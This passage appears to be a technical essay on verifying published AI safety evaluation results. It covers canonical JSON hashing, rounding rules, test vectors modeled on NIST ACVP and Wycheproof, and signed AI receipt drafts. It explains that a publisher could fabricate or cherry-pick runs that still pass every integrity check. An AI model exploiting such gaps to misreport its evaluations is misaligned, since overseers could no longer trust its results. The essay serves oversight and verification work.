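# Specifications and conformance corpora for third-party checking of AI safety evaluation results

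## What an evaluation digest is and what an outsider can check

An evaluation digest is a short machine-readable record of safety tests run on an AI model. It names the model and the tests, gives the counts and scores, and ends in a verdict such as pass or fail. A developer can publish one alongside a new model, and an outside evaluator can publish one about a model someone else developed. Such tests inform major decisions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives examples such as whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it.

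People outside an AI company mostly have to take its evaluation results on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that third parties are right to doubt companies "checking their own homework", and that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. The paper proposes giving auditors deep access to confidential material.

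With an evaluation digest, the evidence behind it and a suitable verifier, anyone can check a limited set of things without the publisher's help. A verifier is software that reads a digest and its evidence and accepts or rejects the digest. For two verifiers to reach the same answer, their developers need a normative specification, a document whose "must" and "must not" rules define which digests are valid and how to compute them. They also need a conformance corpus, a public set of test cases for the verifiers themselves. As of December 2026, no specification and corpus for AI safety results has wide adoption. Existing work consists of prototypes and individual drafts, many of which only their own authors have tested.

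### From a probe to a signed record

An evaluation starts with a probe, which is a single test of the model. It pairs an input, usually a prompt, with a rule for judging the answer. (Interpretability researchers use "probe" for something different, a tool that reads a model's internal activations.) A probe suite is a versioned collection of probes. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so evaluators run each probe many times and keep every output.

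A scoring rule then turns each output into a result. In garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, components called detectors do this. The sample run in garak's *Reading the results*, from July 2023, used one profanity probe to collect 20 outputs from the small model GPT-2. One keyword-based detector passed all 20. Another, with a different word list, passed 17, and garak reported a failure rate of 15%. Both detectors scored the same outputs, so the difference in results came entirely from the scoring rule.

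Re-derivation means recomputing the scores from the recorded outputs and the rule, which anyone who has both can do without access to the model. A rerun takes more resources. It means putting the probes to the model again and comparing the new results with the published ones.

The evaluator calculates aggregates from the individual results, such as a failure rate per probe or the share of probes passed. The evaluation digest contains these aggregates, the names of the model and the suite, the counts and the verdict. The publisher then computes a hash of the record, a fixed-length value that changes if the data change. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash. Finally, the publisher creates a signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data.

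Cryptographers also call a hash a "digest", so from here on, "evaluation digest" means the record and "hash" means the fixed-length value.

### Five questions about a published result

An outsider who receives an evaluation digest may want to know any of five things:

1. Is the record intact?
2. Do the scores follow from the recorded outputs?
3. Did the run happen on the named model?
4. Would a rerun agree?
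5. Do the probes measure safety?

Intactness is the easiest property for an outsider to check. The outsider computes the hash of their copy and compares it with the hash the publisher gave out, a comparison that is only as reliable as the source of the publisher's hash. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage investment portfolios, links its records in a chain of hashes, so that an inconsistent edit breaks the chain at the first altered record. The paper acknowledges that a person who controls the whole store can still replace it and recompute every hash. A signature stops anyone without the signing key from doing this, but the publisher has the key, so someone else must hold a dated copy of the hash. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a format for testing AI agents, describes a current release that writes unsigned files, which anyone handling them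 could edit. Hashing and signing are planned.

An outsider can check a score by re-deriving it. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a prototype that rebuilds an evaluation record from its evidence and compares the result with the original record. The prototype rejected a copy in which Bousetouane had changed a verdict from BLOCK to PASS. Re-derivation requires the recorded outputs, and it works best when the scoring rule is ordinary code, such as a check against a keyword list. If another language model judged the answers, an outsider can confirm that the recorded judgments add up to the published score, but a second judge might well have decided some of them differently.

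A specification and a corpus can deal with both of these questions, given a trusted hash and access to the outputs, but they cannot establish that the run took place. A publisher could invent 60 outputs, score them correctly, hash the record and sign it, and every check so far would succeed. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, likewise acknowledges of its own release that hashes and signatures do not prevent a malicious reporter from fabricating a run or choosing the favorable outcomes before reporting anything. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, a prototype for signing the answers of hosted models, adds that a signature binds a request to an output but does not prove which model weights produced it. If the signer is dishonest, the verifier learns only that this signer signed.

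The gap is wide for any model behind an interface. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) states that a user today cannot check that a response came from the model the developer names. Secure hardware, cryptographic proofs, or an evaluator who ran the probes independently can narrow that gap. A specification may define where such evidence goes in the record, and a corpus may test the code that reads it, but neither supplies the evidence.

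Rerunning an evaluation can give a different result by chance. Suppose a model fails a probe exactly 15% of the time and each attempt is independent. A fresh set of 20 outputs will contain exactly three failures in only about 24% of cases, and none in about 4%. A result with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that fails 5% of the time gets through 20 attempts without a failure about 36% of the time. Exact agreement is therefore the wrong test. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) checks variable AI workflows by running a step again and testing whether the recorded claim falls inside an acceptance region around the new result. A specification can define such a region for evaluation scores, and a corpus can show whether a verifier applies it properly, but someone still has to run the model.

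No file format can settle the last question. Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. One of its examples is a benign request with a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A model that gave a dangerous answer without profanity would pass every profanity list in the garak run. The record could be intact, correctly scored, and from a real run that others could repeat, and still provide almost no evidence about safety.

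### Three probes and two honest records

Even the checks that a specification can support run into a problem at the first step, because a hash function takes bytes and the facts in a record can be written as bytes in many ways.

Take an invented evaluation with three probes and 20 attempts at each. The model never fails probes p1 and p3, and it fails p2 three times, a failure rate of 15%. A probe counts as passed only if no attempt fails, so the model passes two probes out of three, and the verdict rule demands all three. The publisher writes the result in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

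```
{"suite": "demo-1", "model": "model-x", "probes": [
  {"id": "p1", "attempts": 20, "failures": 0, "pass_rate": 1.0},
  {"id": "p2", "attempts": 20, "failures": 3, "pass_rate": 0.85},
  {"id": "p3", "attempts": 20, "failures": 0, "pass_rate": 1.0}],
 "share_passed": 0.67, "verdict": "fail"}
```

An outsider scores the same 60 outputs with a different program and gets this:

```
{"model":"model-x","probes":[
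{"attempts":20,"failures":0,"id":"p1","pass_rate":1},
{"attempts":20,"failures":3,"id":"p2","pass_rate":0.85},
{"attempts":20,"failures":0,"id":"p3","pass_rate":1}],
"share_passed":0.6667,"suite":"demo-1","verdict":"fail"}
```

The two records differ even though nobody has cheated or made a mistake. Their fields are in a different order and their spacing differs. One program wrote a perfect pass rate as 1.0, the Python default, and the other wrote it as 1, the JavaScript default. One author rounded two thirds to 0.67 and the other to 0.6667. Any one of these differences changes the hash, and a reader can't tell from the hash which one is responsible or whether someone has tampered with the record.

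The remedy is a canonical form: a single agreed way to write a record as bytes, so that everyone hashes the same bytes. Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, a working draft, states the requirement exactly. Let enc be the function that writes an object *x* as bytes and dec the function that reads bytes back. Then

dec⁻¹({*x*}) = {enc(*x*)}

In words, the reader accepts as *x* only the bytes that the writer produces for *x*. A program that always writes one half as "1/2" is consistent, but its encoding is not canonical if its reader also accepts "2/4" as one half. The condition fails if several byte strings stand for one object, as in the two records above, or if one byte string stands for several objects.

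For JSON, a common choice of canonical form comes from Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785. It is an informational document and not an internet standard, though its authors write it in the "MUST" and "MUST NOT" language of one. Bousetouane and Guan both build on it. The procedure has few steps:

- Check that the input keeps to a restricted kind of JSON, with no duplicate field names and no number that a standard 64-bit floating-point value cannot express.
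- Remove the whitespace between elements.
- Write strings and numbers exactly as the JavaScript standard does. The number 4.50 becomes 4.5, and 1.0 becomes 1.
- Sort the fields of every object by name, including objects inside other objects, and leave the order of lists alone.
- Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual byte encoding for text.

Canonicalizing the two records removes the differences in field order and spacing and the difference between 1.0 and 1. The publisher can still store the record in its more readable layout, because the canonical form is needed only to compute the hash.

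*Same Data, Different Bytes* (Gao and Clark, 2026) gives some evidence of how much a canonical form helps in practice. AI agents built on six models from two providers checked forwarded copies of 36 JSON data files against the owner's record. Some copies were harmless re-encodings, such as 34.0 in place of 34, and others had altered content. With a checksum (a hash for detecting changes) that already ignored field order and whitespace, the agents both accepted a harmless copy and correctly answered a question from it only 28.5% of the time. With JCS, SHA-256 and a step that unifies equivalent spellings of accented characters, the figure rose to 98.8%. The main gain was fewer false alarms, as correct rejection of altered files rose only from 93.8% to 97.4%. Gao and Clark chose the alterations themselves and ran the study on their own small network, and naturally occurring differences may be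 messier.

JCS specifies how to write a given number, but not how to round a result. Since 0.67 and 0.6667 are different numbers, JCS correctly produces different bytes for them. Recognizing that both stand for two thirds requires information about the evaluation that no general JSON tool has. Whoever writes the record has therefore broken Brömme's condition in both directions before JCS runs, because two thirds now has two spellings and 0.67 could mean two probes out of three or 67 out of 100.

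A specification for evaluation digests therefore needs its own rounding rule. The simplest is to store the whole numbers 2 and 3 instead of their ratio, since JCS writes small whole numbers in only one way and any reader can do the division. If the record must carry a decimal, the specification has to fix the number of places and the method of rounding. Leaving the decimal unrounded is not reliable, because computers round as they calculate, and two programs that average the same failure rates in a different order can get different last digits. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding from right to left gives 0.6.

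Rounding can change the verdict as well as the hash. If the verdict rule in the example had required a share of at least 0.67, the publisher's rounded figure would pass and the outsider's would fail. The specification has to state whether the threshold applies before or after rounding. JCS also removes trailing zeros, turning 0.850 into 0.85. Gao and Clark caution that the number of decimal places sometimes conveys the precision of a measurement, so this can delete information. An author who wants to keep it can store the value as a text string, which JCS leaves unchanged.

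### Where written rules leave gaps

The history of JCS suggests that even a careful specification may not settle every case. Floating-point arithmetic has both a positive and a negative zero, and JCS writes both as 0. The June 2020 text did not specify what a program should do when it reads −0. A later correction, now among the document's verified errata, recommends that the program report an error and normally stop. A −0 can arise in ordinary use. If an evaluation digest lists the change in a failure rate since the last version of a model, and the change is a tiny negative number, Python will round it to −0.0.

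A specification for evaluation records that relied on JCS without adding its own rules would leave other gaps. JCS gives different canonical forms to a record with an empty "errors" field and a record with no such field, and it does not define whether the two mean the same thing. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, tells implementers to set the rules for nulls, numbers, escaped characters and omitted fields together, and not to rely on a programming language's default behavior. The instruction to sign the record is also ambiguous. OpenAgenet supports one older method that signs the text of the hash and two newer ones that sign the canonical bytes, and a signature made one way fails a check made the other way. A record also cannot contain its own hash, so the specification has to list which fields to remove before hashing. Guan removes a field called "attestation" at the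 top level but not deeper fields with that name. A programmer who removed all of them would still get the right hash for most records, so the error would be hard to notice.

Test vectors deal with this. A test vector is one input together with the outcome that a correct verifier must give, and a conformance corpus is a published set of them. Rundgren and colleagues include a few in their document. One lists seven field names, including a Hebrew letter and an emoji, and gives their correct sorted order. JCS sorts by UTF-16, an encoding in which this emoji comes before the letter. A program that sorts by UTF-8 puts the letter first. It would still sort plain English field names correctly, so without this test the error could go unnoticed for years.

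Now suppose the specification for the three-probe example contains the sentence "The share of probes passed must have four decimal places." One programmer rounds two thirds to 0.6667 and another cuts it off at 0.6666, and both have followed the sentence. Two vectors decide between them:

| Test vector | Input | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The three-probe record with a share of 0.6667 | Accept |
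| Invalid | The same record with a share of 0.6666 and a freshly computed hash | Reject |

Both vectors are necessary because a verifier that accepts everything, or one that allows a small tolerance when comparing scores, would pass the valid vector and fail only the invalid one. The invalid vector needs a fresh hash because otherwise a verifier could reject the record for a hash mismatch without checking the rounding.

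The valid vector should also include the canonical bytes and the expected hash, not just the word "accept". *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), a companion to the OpenAgenet design, recommends including both in vectors. A programmer whose software produces a different hash can then use the bytes to find the first character that differs, instead of learning only that something is wrong.

Some inputs should be neither accepted nor rejected. In Gao and Clark's test cases, 21.5 must match 21.500 and the number 7 must not match the text "7", but when the owner's reference cannot be reached, the correct result is "unable to verify". Similarly, a corpus can require a verifier to report that it is unable to verify an evaluation digest whose recorded outputs are missing, instead of guessing.

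A corpus covers only the cases that someone thought to include. The two vectors above distinguish rounding from truncation, but they don't test ties. If a model passes one of 32 probes, the share is exactly 0.03125. To four decimal places, Python's standard rounding function gives 0.0312 and JavaScript's usual formatting function gives 0.0313. Programs using these functions would both pass the two vectors but give different results on a real record. Preventing this requires a third vector for the tie and a matching rule in the specification.

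A conformance corpus tests the verifier, while a probe suite tests the model, though both are versioned collections of test inputs with a rule for judging the response. A verifier that passes every vector in the corpus can therefore correctly confirm the evaluation digest of a model that failed every probe. Adding a fourth probe to the example would change the model's score from two thirds to either three quarters or one half, even if the model stayed the same. Adding a test vector to the corpus would not affect that score.

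It also matters who writes the verifiers. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for AI output with visible evidence, reports that a Python program and a TypeScript program gave identical verdicts on six checks for each of two synthetic records. Both programs came from the authors' organization. If the people there had misread a rule, both programs could easily contain the same error, and so could any test vectors they generated with them.

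## Cryptographic test vectors: an established model for checking independent software

Cryptographers also depend on separately written programs that follow one specification. A browser and a web server from different companies can communicate securely only if both follow the same encryption standard exactly. A program with a subtle error may work normally for years while remaining vulnerable to attack. To catch such errors, someone other than the programmer usually supplies test inputs and the correct outputs.

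The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) generates tests from cryptographic standards through its Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP) and can certify a program that passes. Project Wycheproof, which is community-run, collects inputs that trigger known attacks and past bugs, but it does not issue certificates.

### How ACVP tests a program

NIST and the Canadian government set up their joint testing program in 1995, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*. Testing used to involve emailing zip files of test vectors, and the developers of BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, write that no two files had quite the same format. ACVP replaces them with JSON messages between a server, which generates the tests, and a client, which runs them on the implementation (the particular software or hardware under test). Fussell (2024), in *ACVP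 Protocol*, a working draft, describes the exchange:

1. Registration: the client sends a list of the algorithms that the implementation supports, with the options for each. For a hash function, these include the message lengths it accepts.
2. Prompts: the server generates matching test cases and groups them into vector sets. A prompt here is just a set of numbered inputs without the answers.
3. Responses: the implementation computes an output for each case, and the client sends the outputs back under the same numbers.
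4. Comparison: the server checks the outputs and reports a result for every case.
5. Certification: if all the vector sets have passed, the client can request a certificate, naming the product and its operating environment.

A test case for SHA-256, for example, might contain the three letters "abc". The standard allows exactly one output, which begins ba7816bf in hexadecimal, so comparing a program's output with the correct one requires no judgment.

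The protocol distinguishes wrong answers from other test outcomes. Fussell lists separate labels for a response that never arrived, one that missed the deadline, one that the server has not yet processed, and a server error. If any case fails, the developer has to fix the problem and repeat the whole vector set.

A pass covers only the capabilities the developer registered. NIST's *ACVP XECDH* (2026), the specification for testing one family of key-exchange algorithms, explains that registration determines which algorithms the test server generates vectors for. An implementation that handles only short messages can register only short messages and pass. Anyone reading the result therefore also needs to know which capabilities were registered.

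### Passing the vectors without a certificate

NIST runs two versions of the server. Anyone can request access to the Demo version, which is free. Only accredited laboratories can use the Production version, and accreditation includes an on-site audit. Only a Production run can lead to a certificate, which is a public listing of the vendor, implementation, operating environment and date. NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS* requires a laboratory to take each algorithm through the whole process on Demo before testing it on Production.

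Developers can also request a sample session on Demo, in which the server reveals the expected answers. Production rejects such requests, and nobody can reuse an old vector set to get a new certificate. These restrictions matter because a program that only looks up published answers would pass a published set without implementing the algorithm, but would fail on fresh inputs. NIST publishes vectors for informal checks, but its *CAVP Testing* warns that using them "does not replace validation obtained through the CAVP", NIST's validation program.

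NIST receives the answers but never the implementation, so its server cannot determine whether they came from the named product or from another correct program. The certificate relies on the accredited laboratory to establish that. An evaluation digest has a similar gap, usually with no accredited laboratory to fill it. The certificate also covers only the algorithm, so a product that uses certified algorithms still needs separate validation against FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules.

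### When the test vectors are wrong

The people who write the tests also make mistakes, and NIST's *Releases* (2025), the change log for the ACVP server, lists several. In October 2024 NIST corrected sample files for four hash functions, including SHA2-512, because it had computed the expected values with SHA2-256. A correct implementation of SHA2-512 would have failed those tests. In April 2025 NIST replaced incorrect signatures in another set of samples. Separately, it used an outside contributor's fix to correct the server, which had been marking implementations of one encryption method wrong when they correctly reported a failed decryption.

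Coverage can also be incomplete. ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, requires the signing program to discard any candidate signature that fails one of several checks and try again. Stephan reported in *ML-DSA*, a message to a developers' mailing list, that NIST's sample vectors reached only two of these rejection paths. NIST's April 2025 release added cases for all four paths and one case that requires 64 rejections in a row. In October 2025, NIST reduced the number of these cases while it dealt with a bug that affected them in two of the standard's three versions.

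Because of corrections and additions like these, a claim that software passed the ACVP vectors is incomplete unless it names the version. In January 2025 NIST changed the format for several algorithms so much that developers partway through a test had to abandon their vector sets and request new ones. Publishers of a corpus for evaluation digests should expect to make similar changes. When a verifier's result differs from a vector, the vector may be wrong, so the corpus needs a way to correct vectors while keeping a clear record of which version earlier verifiers passed.

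### Wycheproof and the bugs that ordinary tests miss

Some bugs affect so few inputs that random testing would almost never find them. *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits' account of its own work, describes one in elliptic, a JavaScript library downloaded more than 10 million times a week. Elliptic rejected some valid signatures, but only when the hash of the signed message began with at least four zero bytes, which happens for about one in 4.3 billion messages.

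One of the signature schemes uses only the first 192 bits of a 256-bit hash, so the Elliptic library must drop the last 64. Elliptic first converted the hash to a number, which removed any leading zeros. If the hash began with four zero bytes, Elliptic then measured its length as 224 bits, dropped 32 bits instead of 64, and checked the signature against the wrong value. Wycheproof includes a message with such a hash, so the error appeared on the first run.

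Another Wycheproof test exposed the opposite fault, in which elliptic accepted an invalid signature. A signature in the EdDSA scheme contains a whole number *s* that must be smaller than a fixed number *n*, but elliptic didn't check this. Because the arithmetic wraps around at *n*, like hours on a clock, *s* + *n* works as well as *s*, so anyone with one valid signature could make a second that elliptic would accept for the same message. Two programs can then give different results for the same signature, which is dangerous in systems whose participants must all reach the same conclusion.

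The Trail of Bits researcher found five vulnerabilities in all, three of them minor. This required writing a harness, the code that feeds test vectors to a library, and then reading the source code behind each failure to separate real bugs from false alarms. Maintainers are also not obliged to fix the bugs that test vectors reveal. The leading-zeros bug remained unfixed in November 2025, more than a year after the researcher had reported it to the library's maintainers.

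### Result labels and flags

Every Wycheproof vector is labeled "valid", "invalid" or "acceptable". According to the *Wycheproof* chapter of a Trail of Bits handbook, a program should accept a valid input and reject an invalid one. It may accept or reject an acceptable input, which has some flaw, but not one that makes accepting it an error.

A vector's flags show why it was included. According to an older Wycheproof format document, a flag can record a description, the type of bug, its likely effect, and links to research papers and public vulnerability reports. The types include EDGE_CASE for rare but legitimate inputs, MISSING_STEP for values computed with a step left out, and KNOWN_BUG for errors found earlier in other libraries. The document cautions that a test may fail for a reason other than the problem it was designed to detect.

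Two programs can disagree about an "acceptable" input and both be correct, which is a problem for anyone who wants independent programs to agree. Wycheproof allows this for reasons such as compatibility with older software. Java's standard development kit, for example, once encoded a type of key incorrectly, and some other libraries now accept the faulty encoding so that they can still read those keys. BoringSSL's *Handle "acceptable" Wycheproof inputs unambiguously* describes that library's solution, which is to treat every acceptable input as invalid in its tests unless a developer has listed its flag as an exception. Evaluation digests don't need to stay compatible with decades of old software, so a specification for them can require a single outcome for every vector from the start.

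### From a new bug to a new test vector

Anyone who finds a bug that Wycheproof misses can ask for a new test or submit one for review. In *Edge-case test vectors for ML-DSA / Dilithium*, Endignoux (2024) submitted tests for ML-DSA while it was still a draft standard. They included signatures of the wrong length, signatures with flipped bits, and lists with entries that were out of order, repeated or too numerous. A program that doesn't check the number of entries could write past the end of its memory buffer.

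New vectors often go into existing files, so a developer whose harness already reads those files gets them with the next update and usually has no new code to write. Tests based on one team's experience can reach other libraries this way. BoringSSL's *Update Wycheproof test vectors* records that the library's developers imported a new version of the collection that included signature tests they had contributed.

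Wycheproof began at Google and now belongs to C2SP, the Community Cryptography Specification Project, which also hosts two other collections of cryptographic tests. C2SP's *Wycheproof* describes the project as community-managed. Since the move, the maintainers have removed the harnesses for testing particular libraries, because these found flaws only after a library's developers had committed the code and perhaps released it. They now ask developers to run the vectors on every code change. They have also merged two generations of test files into one, but the original set remains available under a fixed label for anyone who still depends on it.

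In *Crucible*, Kobeissi announced a newer test suite for ML-DSA and ML-KEM that links each test to a type of past bug and to the section of the standard it verifies. ML-KEM is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, also designed to withstand quantum computers. Kobeissi's company ran 1,296 test executions across 15 implementations. It promises to add a test for any bug the suite misses, and reports that developers have largely fixed the bugs the suite was meant to catch (Symbolic Software, 2026). A corpus that every current program passes can still stop an old bug from returning, but it gives little help in choosing between programs.

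### Replaying ACVP samples on three releases

An outsider can test software with published vectors alone, as Frost (August 2026) did in *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors*. The study replayed NIST's ML-KEM samples on releases of noble-post-quantum (TypeScript), liboqs (C), and Go's standard library.

Frost took four files from one commit, a fixed snapshot of NIST's public repository, and recorded a SHA-256 hash for each. If a later download has a different hash, the procedure stops before any test runs. A web address alone would not have been enough, because NIST can change the file at that address. Frost also specified in advance which cases each release could run and which error messages counted as a proper rejection.

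The study provides a similar check on the results. Someone repeating the experiment removes timestamps and running times from each outcome, keeps fields such as the release, case number and status, and sorts the list. Frost then reduces the sorted list to a single hash. Two runs with the same outcomes give the same hash, even if the cases ran in a different order. If the hashes differ, comparing the sorted lists shows which case changed.

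NIST's files contain 240 cases. The table shows how many each release could run, and all of them matched.

| Operation | Cases | noble | liboqs | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate keys | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Create and encrypt a shared secret | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Recover the shared secret | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Check a public key | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Check a private key | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
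| Total | 240 | 240 | 240 | 70 |

Frost ran everything three times, which produced 2,160 records. Of these, 1,650 matched NIST's answers and 510 were unsupported, all for Go. There were no wrong answers, no errors and no changes between repetitions.

The unsupported cases come from limits in Go's public interface and do not indicate faults in its arithmetic. Go omits the smallest of ML-KEM's three sizes. It also stores a private key as a 64-byte seed, while NIST's files contain the expanded key, which is 2,400 or 3,168 bytes long for the sizes Go offers. Frost could have written code to expand the seed, but the test would then have partly tested Frost's code. Leaving the unsupported cases out of the totals would have given all three releases a perfect score and hidden that Go had run fewer than a third of the cases.

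A run with no failures could mean that the checking software passes everything. Frost tested for this by changing one byte in one expected answer, which produced exactly one failure and 239 passes. Reversing one expected accept-or-reject verdict had the same result. A deliberately malformed response produced an error and did not count as a rejection. Test harnesses often fail to distinguish errors from rejections. The harness that the Trail of Bits handbook prints for elliptic's EdDSA code counts any exception during the check as a rejection, so a library that crashed for an unrelated reason would pass an "invalid" vector.

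The evidence is narrow, as Frost acknowledges. Frost wrote the harness, ran it on one computer and interpreted the results, and nobody else has reproduced them yet. The three repetitions used the same inputs, so the 1,650 matches represent only 550 combinations of release and case. Liboqs returns the same general error code for an invalid key as for other internal failures, so counting that code as a rejection depends on the documented behavior of one version. The three releases may also share earlier code or reasoning. Above all, the study used only NIST's published samples and involved no session with NIST's server, so it certifies nothing. It also did not examine whether the programs erase secrets from memory or generate good random numbers.

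### How far the analogy extends to AI evaluations

Frost's comparison was possible because the ML-KEM standard determines the correct output for every input. The same can be true of a specification for verifying evaluation digests. A given record, set of recorded outputs and version of the specification should determine a single correct canonical form, hash, score and verdict.

Test vectors for the scoring arithmetic need to cover ordinary cases, as in ACVP, and rare ones, as in Wycheproof. Like a hash with leading zeros, a rounding tie at exactly 1/32 may not occur in thousands of real records. If a language model judged the answers, the vector must include the recorded judgments as inputs.

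Certification may matter less here than in cryptography. The buyer of a sealed device usually has to rely on a laboratory, but someone checking an evaluation digest can choose an open-source verifier and test it against the whole corpus themselves.

Randomness is only part of the reason the analogy fails for the model's behavior. ML-KEM also uses random numbers in normal operation, but its tests supply them as inputs, which fixes the output. Fixing a language model's random seed is less effective. Users of a hosted model often cannot set the seed, and even with a fixed seed, tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic between runs can change the next word and therefore the rest of the answer.

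Perfect repeatability wouldn't solve the larger problem that no standard defines the correct answer to a prompt. If two implementations of ML-KEM return different secrets for the same test case, at least one of them is wrong. But a question about a drug dose has many safe answers and many dangerous ones, so two language models may give different answers that are both safe, or identical answers that are harmful.

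A probe suite can still make each newly discovered attack a permanent test, as Wycheproof does, but a pass is weaker evidence about a model than about a cryptographic library. Once elliptic's developers add the missing check on *s*, the library will reject that forged signature every time, whereas an attack that has failed against a model 20 times may still succeed on the next attempt.

Test vectors can still check how a verifier applies an acceptance region to a rerun. Suppose that, under a specification, a rerun of 20 attempts agrees with the original if the number of failures differs by no more than three. If the published count is three failures, one vector would contain a rerun with six failures and require the verifier to report agreement, and another would contain a rerun with seven and require it to report disagreement. The vectors cannot test whether a margin of three is sensible,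 which is a statistical question.

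## Receipt formats for AI systems: specifications published with test vectors

In 2026 several developers published formats for signed records about AI systems, along with test vectors for the software that verifies them. The records describe an AI system's identity, a decision, or a single call to a model, and none of the formats covers safety evaluations. But designing them raised questions that would also arise in a specification for evaluation digests, such as which fields to allow and how a verifier should report a rejection.

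The formats are published as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author replaces it. The drafts discussed here are individual submissions, not IETF standards.

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) specifies a receipt for a decision to allow or block a request to a language model. *AID-1 Provider-Independent Conformance Requirements and Test-Vector Model* (Watts, 2026) defines tests for software that checks the identities and permissions of AI systems. *Judgment Event Protocol (JEP)* (Wang, 2026) specifies a record of a judgment, delegation, termination or verification by a person or an AI system, and its tests are in a companion draft, *JEP Conformance and Test Suite* (Wang,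 2026). The table gives the status of these documents in early December 2026.

| Draft | Latest version | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Attestation Receipts | 02, August 8, 2026 | February 9, 2027 |
| AID-1 conformance | 00, September 1, 2026 | March 5, 2027 |
| JEP | 07, September 26, 2026 | March 30, 2027 |
| JEP conformance | 00, May 4, 2026 | November 5, 2026 (expired) |

### The fields of an AI Attestation Receipt

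Chueayen's company, Aqta, runs a gateway between business software and AI model providers. The gateway decides whether to pass on each request and returns a signed receipt of that decision. The receipt is a JSON object with twelve required fields, shown here with values from a test vector in the draft.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Version of the format and signature method | 1 |
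| attestation_id | Unique identifier of the receipt | An identifier ending in 0001 |
| trace_id | Issuer's identifier for the model call | trace-tv-001 |
| org_id | Organization the decision concerns | org-test-vectors |
| request_hash | SHA-256 hash of the request's canonical form | 64 characters, starting 8f3a |
| model | Provider and model | gpt-4o |
| outcome | The decision | ALLOWED |
| policy_applied | Sorted list of policy names | budget_guard |
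| cost_prevented_eur | Issuer's estimate of money saved | 0 |
| timestamp | Date and time with time zone | April 23, 2026, 10:15:30 UTC |
| public_key | Issuer's public key | 32 bytes |
| signature | Signature over all the other fields | 64 bytes |

The outcome can also be BLOCKED, SUPPRESSED (the gateway stopped a runaway loop) or PASSED, an older word for ALLOWED. Three optional fields link a receipt to an earlier one and name the specification.

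The receipt has no field for the model's answer. If a gateway had issued receipts for the 20 attempts at probe p2 in the earlier three-probe example, the receipts could show that the gateway let 20 prompts through, but not that three of the answers failed.

### Seven verification steps

Chueayen sets out what a verifier does with a receipt:

1. Check that every required field is present and has the right type and format. The request hash, for example, must have 64 lowercase hexadecimal characters.
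2. Check that the receipt has no unknown top-level fields.
3. Check any optional fields. A receipt that names an earlier receipt must also include a hash for it.
4. Check that the outcome is one of the four permitted words.
5. Compare the public key in the receipt with a trusted copy of the issuer's key.
6. Remove the signature and rebuild the canonical form of the remaining fields.
7. Check the signature against those bytes and the trusted key.

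The trusted key in step 5 has to come from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise a forger could sign a false receipt with a new key, include the matching public key, and pass every other step.

The canonical form in step 6 resembles JCS but has its own rule for numbers. Python writes 0.00001 as 1e-05, while JavaScript writes it as 0.00001. Chueayen therefore forbids issuers to sign numbers so small or large that common programs write them differently, and requires them to round before signing. Under this rule, an evaluation digest could not give a failure rate of one in 100,000 as a decimal, but could give it as two whole numbers, 1 and 100,000.

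A programmer who follows the steps literally could miss duplicate field names. The draft requires a verifier to reject a receipt in which a field name occurs twice, but this rule is part of the canonical form, so the programmer would not reach it until step 6. By then the duplicate may be gone, because the standard JSON readers in Python and JavaScript keep the last value and silently discard the earlier one. The program has to check for duplicates while it reads the file.

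The other detail is how policy names are sorted. Chueayen requires "lexicographic" order but doesn't define it for characters outside the English alphabet. By default, Python and JavaScript sort the Hebrew letter and the emoji from the JCS test in opposite orders, so a list containing both could be in order for a verifier written in one language and out of order for a verifier written in the other.

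If a vector contradicts the draft, the draft takes precedence and the vector needs correcting. This rule works only when the text is clear. The draft calls for a "provider-qualified" model name, but its example, gpt-4o, does not name a provider, and the draft defines no syntax for determining whether the example is wrong. The draft also links to the current state of Aqta's test repository instead of a fixed version, so the vectors can change while the draft stays the same.

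### What a valid receipt does not establish

In July 2026, Chueayen still claimed in the abstract of version 01 that an outsider could verify "what was decided". Two weeks later, in version 02, Chueayen narrowed this to what the issuer's signing key attested was decided.

The draft lists several things that need other evidence:

- when the receipt came into existence, since the issuer chooses the timestamp
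- that the named model ran
- that the issuer did not leave out other decisions
- that the decision was correct
- that receipts signed before someone stole the key are still trustworthy

Most of these limits would also apply to a signed evaluation digest. Linking receipts in a chain does not prevent omissions, because an issuer can leave a decision out of the chain or issue receipts with no links.

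The request hash lets someone who already has a request confirm that it matches, but it does not reliably hide the request, because anyone can hash likely candidates and compare the results. A publisher who wanted to keep probes secret would have the same problem if the prompts were short or easy to guess.

### Closed and extensible field sets

Chueayen says the rule of rejecting unknown top-level fields keeps independent verifiers simple and stops the meaning of a receipt from drifting unnoticed.

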